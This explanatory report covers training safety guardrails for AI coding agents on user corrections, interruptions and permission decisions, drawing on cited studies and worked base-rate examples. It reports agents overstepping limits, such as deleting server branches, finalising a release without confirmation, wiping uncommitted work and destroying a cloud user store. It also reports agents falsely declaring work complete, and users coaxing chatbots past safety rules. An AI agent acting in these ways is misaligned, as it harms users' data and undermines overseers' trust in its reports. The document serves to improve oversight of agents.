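# Training the safety checks of AI agents on user corrections

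## What it means to train a guardrail on user behaviour

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A guardrail is an automatic check, separate from the agent, that allows or blocks an action the agent proposes. Developers can improve a guardrail by training it on past decisions labelled with the right answer, but labels from qualified reviewers are expensive. Training a guardrail on user behaviour means deriving labels from cheaper evidence that users produce in their ordinary work, such as when they tell the agent to undo what it has just done, refuse it permission, give up on a session or ask for a human.

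### Where the guardrail sits

Unlike a chatbot, which only replies, an agent may do a lot of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a project's code). It listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Each step was a tool call, a request to run one operation with particular arguments, and only the last could destroy anything.

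By the time a user writes again, the agent has usually finished a batch of actions for the user to react to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, and a typical session had about four such turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the median turn at around 45 seconds, though by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

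In the design that *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests, the guardrail intercepts every proposed tool call before execution, along with its arguments and the agent's current plan. It passes the call, blocks it, or returns feedback so the agent can try again. Guardrails make this decision in different ways. *guardscope* (2026) lists toolkits in which developers write sequences of checks, classifiers that screen text with a dedicated model, and guardrails that are themselves agents and reason over the whole series of actions. "Training" can mean any update based on labels, whether to a classifier's weights or to a store of written rules that the classifier uses.

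These checks have become common. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier now decides whether to allow many actions that once needed a person's approval.

A guardrail that must either allow or block an action can make two kinds of error. A false allow lets a dangerous action through, and a false block stops a safe one. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails that adapt after deployment, notes that false allows can leak private information or authorise unsafe actions, while false blocks obstruct legitimate work. A developer can eliminate false allows by blocking everything, or false blocks by blocking nothing, but to keep both low, the developer needs to know which past decisions were wrong.

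### Why expert labels are scarce

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so a reviewer who reads tool calls at random will mostly read harmless ones. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public programming interface and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, and irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are often appropriate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a command can reach. The guardrail reviewed the remaining 720 and denied seven. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few possibly dangerous cases, so they measured safety on synthetic ones.

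Anthropic assembled a test set of 52 real dangerous actions for its guardrail, compared with 10,000 calls of ordinary traffic. Anthropic explains that the number is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so even this carefully built set depended on people noticing the dangerous actions.

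Labelled examples are also expensive, which makes their rarity a bigger problem. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in their paper on *Snorkel*, a system for building training data without hand labelling, observed that training sets become enormously expensive when only subject experts can label them. They also found that projects change their definitions partway through and then have to relabel the data. Tool calls are hard to review because the text of a call may not settle whether it was permissible. *LEANGUARD* (2026) makes this point about agents that issue refunds or change customer accounts. Whether policy permits a well-formed refund request may still depend on the state of the account, what the user has already authorised, or whether the agent has tried the same refund before. A reviewer has to reconstruct all of that before giving a verdict.

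The right answer also varies between organisations. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if the public can read it. Anthropic uses this example to explain why its guardrail now checks the destination. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one coworker may share information with another for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need to know. Some developers therefore make the policy an input. *AdaGuard* (2026), for instance, trains a guard model to judge an agent's behaviour against rules that the user supplies. This helps if the organisation has written its rules down. If it has not, the agent's users are the people who know what is acceptable, which is much of the appeal of learning from them.

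### Evidence that nobody asked for

Implicit feedback is evidence about quality or safety that a developer infers from what users do, without asking them for a rating. The idea is much older than agents. Kelly and Teevan's *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* surveys its early use in search and recommendation, where researchers tracked how long people read a page and whether they saved or printed it. This feedback was plentiful and required no extra effort from users, but it could be inaccurate because what people do may not reflect what they intend. For example, a page can stay open while nobody reads it.

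In one experiment in their survey, eight users read about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks and rated their interest in each, while the researchers timed them. The best rule the researchers found was to count an article as interesting if the user spent more than 20 seconds on it. Of the articles the rule picked out, 70% were interesting, but it found only 30% of all the interesting ones. That may be good enough for recommending articles, but a guardrail that found only 30% of dangerous actions would be a poor one.

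The signals are different with agents. A correction is a message or act that rejects, redirects or repairs what the agent has just done, and a denial is a refusal when the agent asks for permission. Abandonment is a session that ends without the user saying whether the task succeeded. Escalation means handing the case to a human. How often users do these things, and what they mean by them, are empirical questions.

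Learning from such signals is a form of weak supervision, which Ratner and colleagues describe as the use of cheaper label sources that are noisier or rest on rules of thumb. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* also starts from the high cost of labelling. Weak labels are ones that the developer knows are sometimes wrong. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that a larger volume of labels may compensate for their lower quality, but *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* warns that adding more weakly labelled data can make a model worse, which seldom happens with correct labels.

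Whether more labels help depends largely on whether the errors are random. Suppose every label flips with the same probability ρ, whatever the action. If a certain type of action is dangerous with probability p, then a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p of its labels will be "dangerous". So long as ρ is below one half, this share rises with p, so riskier types of action still get a larger share of danger labels than safer types, and with enough data the order becomes clear. A developer who knows ρ can also calculate p from this share. Random errors are still a serious problem when danger is rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and 1% of labels flip, about ten in every eleven danger labels are wrong. But more data reduces the effect of these errors on the estimated risk of each type of action.

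Systematic bias is different, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the action itself or on the user's interest in it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports an example from the logs of two public chatbot services. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Some were trying to talk it out of its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. A guardrail trained to allow whatever pleases users would learn from these conversations to allow actions it should block, and more conversations like them would reinforce the error.

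Experiments on learning from feedback do not always include this kind of error. Kim and colleagues tested their method against noisy reports by flipping each reported label independently, with a fixed probability of up to 20%. They acknowledge that live reports may be correlated or systematically noisy. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models users somewhat more realistically. In its simulation, users always react when the true label is positive and react half the time when it is negative. Cases without a reaction are treated as unlabelled, not as approval.

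### An invented week

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls in one week, of which 100 are dangerous. The guardrail blocks 80 of the dangerous calls and 400 safe ones. Users object to only some of its decisions.

| What happened | Calls | Users object | Users say nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous call, blocked (correct block) | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe call, blocked (false block) | 400 | 100 | 300 |
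| Dangerous call, let through (false allow) | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Safe call, let through (correct allow) | 99,500 | 50 | 99,450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 172 | 99,828 |

Recall is the share of dangerous calls that the guardrail blocks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false block rate is the share of safe calls that it blocks, here 400 out of 99,900, or 0.4%. These figures are realistic for a current system. Anthropic reported that its guardrail blocked 0.4% of the safe actions in its test and missed 17% of the 52 dangerous ones.

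Precision, the share of blocked calls that were dangerous, is 80 out of 480 here, or 17%, even though the guardrail blocks only one safe call in 250. It is this low because of the base rate, the share of all calls that are dangerous, which is one in 1,000 this week. If the base rate were one in 100, a guardrail with the same recall and false block rate would have a precision of about two thirds. Overall accuracy is no use as a measure at such low base rates, because a guardrail that allowed every call would score 99.9%, higher than this one's 99.58%.

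The developer has the guardrail's own decisions and 172 objections, but not the numbers in the table's first column. To fill in that column, an expert would have to review calls that nobody complained about. A reviewer who drew at random from the calls the guardrail allowed would read about 5,000 for each false allow found.

Suppose the developer takes users' reactions at face value, so that an objection means the guardrail was wrong and silence means it was right. The developer then labels 412 calls as dangerous: the 360 blocks that nobody protested and the 52 allowed calls that drew a complaint. Only 62 of the 412 are dangerous. The labels therefore have a recall of 62% and a precision of 15%, both lower than those of the guardrail they are supposed to improve. A developer who scored the guardrail against these labels would also overestimate its precision, putting it at 75%.

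How much a complaint reveals depends on whether the guardrail blocked the call or allowed it. Users protest a quarter of the false blocks and a quarter of the correct ones, so in this week the odds that a block was a mistake are five to one with or without a protest. A complaint about an allowed call raises the chance that the call was dangerous from about one in 5,000 to one in 26, which makes it well worth an expert's time. But 18 of the 20 false allows draw no complaint, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the 99,450 safe calls that also draw none. Real users may protest more selectively than these invented ones, or notice more. For which decisions can a log of complaints replace expert labels?

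## What corrections and interruptions record

The log holds the user's messages, the agent's replies and the tool calls in between, but complaints aren't labeled, so the developer has to identify them. Usually, a language model reads each user message after the first, along with the conversation before it, and classifies whether the user is accepting the agent's latest work or objecting to it. "Undo that" is easy to classify, but "Make the button blue" is harder because it could be a complaint about a green button or just the next item on the user's list.

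Interruptions are easier to find than corrections. When a user stops the agent partway through a turn, coding tools such as Claude Code write a marker into the log, so the developer needs no classifier to detect them. The marker records when the user objected but not why, which the user may or may not explain in the next message.

A correction or an interruption is evidence that the user noticed something they did not want. But the developer of a guardrail wants to know whether a particular tool call should have gone ahead. A user can dislike a safe action, or the result of ten actions of which only one was dangerous.

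### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend devised a scheme in 2024 for sorting people's reactions to chatbots, and Liu and colleagues adopted it for their own study. It has four negative categories and one positive one. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has just deleted the old branches on the server, when the user meant only their local copies. The user might write any of these:

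- Rephrasing the request: "By old branches I meant the ones on my laptop."
- Pointing out an error without a fix: "No, that's wrong."
- Pointing out an error with a fix: "You deleted them on the server. Restore those and delete my local copies."
- Asking for clarification: "Which branches did you delete?"
- Praise: "Great, thanks."

The same deletion could lead to any of the five reactions. Which one appears in the log depends on what the user has noticed and how they write, so the category is a poor guide to how dangerous the action was. A user who says thanks may not have looked at the server yet. The correction with a fix is the most useful of the five because it identifies both a call the guardrail should have blocked and one it should have allowed. The request for clarification is the weakest evidence, since people also ask what an agent did out of curiosity.

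To see how often such reactions occur, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, more than 400 messages in total. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare models, and WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, 85 of 86 WildChat messages contained feedback. These high rates partly reflect a broad definition. One of the study's examples of feedback is a user asking the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which many people would regard as an ordinary next request.

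People can apply the scheme fairly consistently. Two of the researchers separately labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether the message was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact category.

Automatic detection did much worse. The researchers gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with worked examples in the prompt. Its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%, so it missed almost two thirds of the messages that contained feedback. Its recall was 69.2% on an easier set of short excerpts, each ending in a message already known to contain feedback. Later models are better, but they still do worse than people in the more recent figures below.

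Training on this feedback does not always improve a model. Liu and colleagues tried two training methods on small chatbots. The first pushed the model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints, without using the content of the feedback. With this method, Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a set of long and detailed requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which logs they used. The other model, Mistral-7B, gained about 31 points with one set of logs and almost nothing with the other.

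The second approach used the content of the complaint. A stronger model rewrote each criticised answer to address the user's objection, and the researchers trained the small models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they also trained the small models on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts. Training on the rewritten answers gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench. In one WildBench comparison, it led to a score of 31.8, against 56.2 for training on the answers to random prompts.

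One explanation the researchers offer is that complaints often express something the user had left unsaid. A model trained on them learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps with short, vague questions and hurts when the instructions are already clear. A guardrail does not write answers, so the result applies to it only loosely, but it could go wrong in a similar way. If one user objects when the agent pushes code to a shared repository, a guardrail that learns that users do not want this will obstruct a later user who asks for it.

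### How often users push back against coding agents

Chatbot logs contain few of the actions that a guardrail checks, but the coding agent logs in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contain many. The logs come from a tool made by the company Entire.io, which records coding agent sessions and links them to the code that the developer finally commits. Developers who install it on public projects can choose to publish the records, and the researchers' software keeps searching GitHub for new ones. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls.

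In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the total, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in words after 45.7%. One or the other happened in 50.2% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Some papers give the rates as 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback because they use the first release of the dataset, from April 2026, which had fewer than a third as many sessions.

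A user message counts as pushback here if it redirects the agent (a correction), refuses or reverses its work (a rejection), or reports that something is broken (a failure report). Corrections include messages in which users supply missing context or change their minds. The classifier's instructions give the example "on second thought, skip the tests," which is not a complaint about anything the agent did.

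The labels are also imperfect. To keep costs down, Baumann and colleagues labelled the messages with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read the full session up to each message. On 100 messages that two people had labelled, it was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time about the exact category. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, scored 83% and 74%. The two people agreed on 94% and 89% of messages before they discussed their differences. An error rate of about one in five may not matter much for an overall percentage, where some of the mistakes cancel out, but it matters more to a developer who wants to use each message as a training label.

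Other details in the dataset suggest that much of this pushback has little to do with danger. Work on the visual interface of websites and apps was one of the two prompt topics with the highest pushback rate, at 74%, and users often know what they want from such work only when they see it. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan for approval, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. Those users stopped the agent before it had changed any code, so there may have been no harmful call for a guardrail to catch. In another case, the user asked for an edit to a README file, a project's introductory document, but the agent started running installation commands, which were outside the request. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The log marks both kinds of interruption the same way.

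The sample is unusual because its users are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own code. If a developer gives up on a session and commits nothing, the record may never reach the dataset.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) defines pushback more narrowly than SWE-chat does. Its classifier instructions include users who correct, reject or interrupt the agent, or who change direction because of what the agent did. They also include questions that cast doubt on a choice the agent made. Adding information that the agent could not have had does not count, whereas supplying missing context may count under the SWE-chat definition. The narrower definition is a better starting point for safety labels because it excludes users who merely thought of something new.

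They used this definition in a study with 16 people who supplied their own recorded sessions. The plan was to replay part of each session with different agents and a simulated version of the user, starting from a moment of pushback if possible. The classifier found a suitable moment in six of the 16 sessions. Participants never checked the classifier's judgements, so the study does not establish how accurately a model recognises pushback. They rated 49% of the simulated user's replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three participants said that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go, so a model may correctly identify what a user objected to and still misjudge how much they cared.

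Another experiment in the same paper tested whether objections are worth acting on. The researchers replayed 89 recorded sessions with one agent told to avoid the behaviour the user had objected to and another told to repeat it. They scored each replay on the share of the user's goals it met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided the behaviour won 66.3% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half. The test is somewhat circular, because the simulated users came from the same recordings as the objections. With three simpler simulated users, the win rate was between 51% and 56%, which could be chance. Even at face value, the result shows only that corrections help an agent serve the user who made them, because the scores didn't measure safety.

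### What the complaints are about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories to find out what users object to. About 5,800 of the sessions come from SWE-chat. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, which some developers had published with their code. Roughly 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the others on the command line.

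The researchers first had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and write up every episode in which the agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant. It needed the whole session because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. Each episode had to include direct quotations from the log and a visible objection from the user, so cases where a developer silently fixed the agent's code did not count.

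This first pass produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. Sometimes the model used its own standard of good conduct and faulted an agent for not asking first, when the user had shown no sign of minding. In other cases it recorded work as not done when the work might have taken place outside the recorded chat. A second pass compared every episode with its quotations and kept 16,118, or 54%. Two reviewers read 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine. They also read 30 full sessions to look for missed episodes, and the average score was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means that none were missed.

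The discarded half of the episodes is a warning for anyone building a similar pipeline, because a model that looks for agent misbehaviour will also report actions the user didn't object to. When the researchers removed the detailed list of reasons for discarding an episode, the second pass kept more episodes, and 27 of the 30 they checked by hand were false.

The count also depends heavily on the definition. In the command-line sessions, most of which come from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about five breakdown episodes per 100 user messages. Baumann and colleagues found about 46 messages of pushback per 100. Some of the gap arises because one episode can span several messages and because Tang and colleagues used an earlier set of sessions. But most pushback under the broad definition evidently does not count as a breakdown under the strict one.

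The 16,118 episodes fall into seven main kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes belong to more than one.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling for a user who expected separate pages |
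| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete when it still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed old configuration for errors in the code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a document when the user had only asked about it |
| Botched a command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the user's command line did not accept |

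These shares reflect what users complain about, which is not exactly what goes wrong. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to send a message when an instruction is broken but may fix a small bug without comment. Complaints also recur. A session had a 52% chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same repository had at least one, compared with 34% otherwise, and all seven kinds tended to recur. The number of separate problems may therefore be far smaller than the number of corrections.

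The researchers also classified each episode by the damage it did.

| Damage | Share of episodes |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.08% |
| Cost the user effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damaged code or systems, easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damaged code or systems, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not visible in the log | 0.91% |

The fourth row covers 11 of the 16,118 episodes. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. In five episodes, the damage was outside the project, for instance in a cloud service.

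Lasting damage is rare among the things users complain about, but the exact share is uncertain because severity was the hardest thing to label. The model matched the agreed human answer in only 64% of test cases, and the two human reviewers matched each other in 71%. When the researchers repeated the whole process on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the share of episodes with lasting damage stayed below 2%. Two per cent of the 16,118 episodes would be about 320.

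The 90.5% covers cases in which the agent's mistake never reached the project, including mistakes the user caught in time. Someone who stops an agent a second before it deletes a database has lost only a little effort. Tang and colleagues warn against taking the figure as proof that agents are safe, since developers are catching the errors as they happen. For training a guardrail, that near miss is as good an example of a dangerous action as a completed deletion, but a developer who kept only the episodes with real damage would discard it.

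### Separating safety from everything else

Most corrections concern quality or preference. If a developer turned all 16,118 episodes into examples of actions to block, the guardrail would learn to stop buggy code and unwanted page designs. Tests and code review already deal with those, and blocking them would add many false blocks. Before writing safety labels, the developer has to pick out the scope violations, where the agent went beyond its task, and the unauthorised acts, where it did something the user or organisation had not permitted.

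The two most promising rows of the first table are violated instructions, with about 6,200 episodes, and actions beyond the request, with about 1,600, but even these are mixed. The violated instructions include agents that ran destructive commands without permission and agents that kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them not to. The second group of users was complaining about too much caution, so labeling those episodes as dangerous would reverse the meaning of their complaint.

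A better filter is based on the action behind the complaint. The developer should first check whether a tool call caused the problem, then whether that call went beyond what the user had asked for or permitted at the time. A call that meets both conditions is a candidate for a safety label, and calls that could have done more damage should be reviewed sooner. Command-line logs are likely to yield more candidates than logs from code editors. Violated instructions made up 49% of command-line episodes, compared with 32% in editors, and damage from command-line episodes was more likely to reach outside the project.

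It can be hard to tell which tool call a correction refers to. Liu and colleagues assumed that feedback always concerned the chatbot's latest reply, but acknowledged that users sometimes mean an earlier one. When an agent takes around ten actions per message, several actions in the latest turn alone could have prompted the correction. Users also describe the outcome they dislike more often than the command that caused it.

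Four messages from these studies show how the filter works. The first, from the SWE-chat instructions, is "on second thought, skip the tests". Suppose the agent was running tests because the user had asked for them. The guardrail was then right to allow those calls, and the message supports no label against them. Running tests after the message would violate the user's new instruction, though harmlessly.

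The second comes from a user who had asked why one of their slides was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, and the user replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". Here a tool call did cause the problem, because the agent edited the slides when the user had only asked a question. The message supports weakly labeling the edit as out of scope, but not as dangerous, since the user could easily reverse it. Whether a guardrail should stop edits like this depends on how much interruption its users will tolerate.

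In the third case, the user asked the agent to check that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten tasks were done. The user then tried the feature and pasted in a database error, "no such column: extra_ips". The agent's report was wrong, but the user is objecting to that report, not to a tool call that a guardrail should have blocked, so the message provides no label. It would be more useful for training the agent to report its work honestly.

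The last message came from a user who wanted to let customers log in without passwords. The agent changed the configuration of the cloud service that stored the customers' accounts, which replaced the store and destroyed existing user data. After a later attempt produced an error, the user wrote that "your changes were going to delete the user pool AGAIN". This supports labelling both changes as dangerous, the first because it destroyed data and the second because it would have. A reviewer still has to work out which calls to label, because the agent edited text files that describe the cloud service, and those edits had no effect until someone applied them. If the agent ran the command that applied them, the label belongs on that command. If the user ran it, the guardrail had only the file edit to check, and the developer must decide whether it could have detected the danger from the edit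 alone.

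## What approvals and denials record

Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky step. The answer is easier to use as a training label than a correction is, because it is a yes or no about a single tool call, while a correction may leave unclear which action the user meant. The value of these answers as safety labels depends on how often users deny dangerous requests and how often they deny safe ones.

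### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured the first rate in the research behind its August 2026 decision to make automatic checking the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt could do no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands.

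| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. For training a guardrail on denials, the "Classifier allowed" column matters more than the totals, because it shows the 116 commands the classifier missed. The testers' denials would have corrected six of those misses, but their approvals would have labeled the other 110 as safe.

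Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session denied it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that builds up as prompts repeat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

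Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and people with nothing of their own at stake may pay less attention than usual. But users also let dangerous actions through in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Of those run with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Standing permissions may have let some of these actions through without an approval prompt.

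### How much one click changes the odds

The second rate, how often people deny safe requests, has to come from ordinary use. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests. Since nearly all requests are safe, 3% is a fair estimate of this rate.

The likelihood ratio of a denial is the probability that a user denies a dangerous request divided by the probability that they deny a safe one. With these rates, it is 13.6% divided by 3%, or about 4.5. Multiplying the initial odds that a request is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after a denial. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a denial raises them to 4.5 to 999, a probability of about 0.45%. The ratio for an approval is 86.4% divided by 97%, or about 0.89, so an approval lowers the probability of danger from 0.10% to about 0.09%.

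In 100,000 such requests, users would deny about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 3,000 safe ones. If the developer labelled every denied request as dangerous, more than 99% of those labels would be wrong. Users would approve the other 86 dangerous requests, which would enter the training data as safe.

The calculation combines rates from different settings: the 13.6% comes from planted commands in a test, and the 3% from people doing their own work. Real users may be more alert than the testers were. But even if they denied every dangerous request, only one denial in 30 would concern a dangerous request, assuming they deny 3% of all requests and one request in 1,000 is dangerous.

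Fatigue weakens approvals as evidence more than it weakens denials. At the 5% catch rate seen late in sessions, an approval has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, so it provides almost no evidence. A late denial might still be as informative as an early one if tired users also deny fewer safe requests, but Anthropic did not report how the denial rate for safe requests varies with session length.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates in a single experiment. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, for instance by reading the user's bank transactions. The group denied 59.6% of the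 excessive actions and 5.9% of the required ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10.

Seven of the 18 actions were excessive, and roughly 87% of this group's denials fell on those seven. If only one action in 1,000 had been excessive, the same behaviour would have produced a figure of about 1%. The participants' task was also easy, with only 18 prompts, all in plain language. An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Only seven participants approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

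### Why people say yes

An approval may record a judgement that the action is safe, or just a wish to get on with the work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues argue that developers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because fatigue and deadlines can both produce it.

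In Yan's experiment, participants said before the simulated day how they wanted the assistant to handle various examples. One group then set general rules for the assistant. In that group, 56 of the later prompts concerned excessive actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

Keeping only the approvals of careful or experienced people would not solve the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). People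 who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code tended to pay closer attention to risky actions.

Even a user who reads every prompt may not be able to tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. A user who approves it is judging the text of the command, but the developer needs a label for the script itself.

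An approval is also consent, and consent to one action may not extend to the next. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. A guardrail trained to predict approvals would probably make this mistake more often.

### Why people say no

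Denials are rarer and usually more deliberate, but many have nothing to do with danger. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The question covered all interventions, so the reasons for denying permission may differ, but the answers suggest that denials, like corrections, mix safety concerns with preferences.

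Some users deny actions that they want done. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. Others refuse whole categories of action. In the survey, 56.1% said they would not grant administrator access for any task. A guardrail trained on these denials would learn how much some people want to delegate and block the same actions for users who are happy to delegate them.

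The scope of a denial can also be unclear. Salerno and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to read a file of passwords. A user who refuses may object only to opening that file, or to any action that requires a password. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was debugging, and the agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. If the log contains only the word "deny", the developer has to guess whether the later actions should get the same label.

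### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have studied a similar habit for more than 20 years. Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may conflict with a patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function, and the doctor can usually override the warning. An override is similar to an approval because a person lets an action proceed after a prompt to reconsider. In the hospital research, pharmacists and physicians also reviewed patients' records to judge which overrides were appropriate, and logs of agent permissions usually lack judgments of this kind.

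*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one study, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. A developer with only the click data would have concluded that both kinds of alert were equally useless, and might have switched off the kidney alerts, which doctors were usually wrong to override.

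Five of the studies measured harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

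Expert reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97, but the share of drug interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. The hospitals had different alerts and patients, but each study also wrote its own criteria. If a team hires reviewers to check an agent's permission log, their verdicts will probably depend heavily on the written rules they are given.

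Some hospital researchers have trained models on doctors' responses to drug alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies that used AI to improve these alerts, some by predicting how doctors would respond. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and no study had tested its model on data from elsewhere. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of users' permission choices for agents, which predicts with 85.1% accuracy whether a user will share data. Accuracy here means agreement with the user's own choice, so a model that reproduced every choice, including careless approvals, would score perfectly.

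### Prompts that would give better labels

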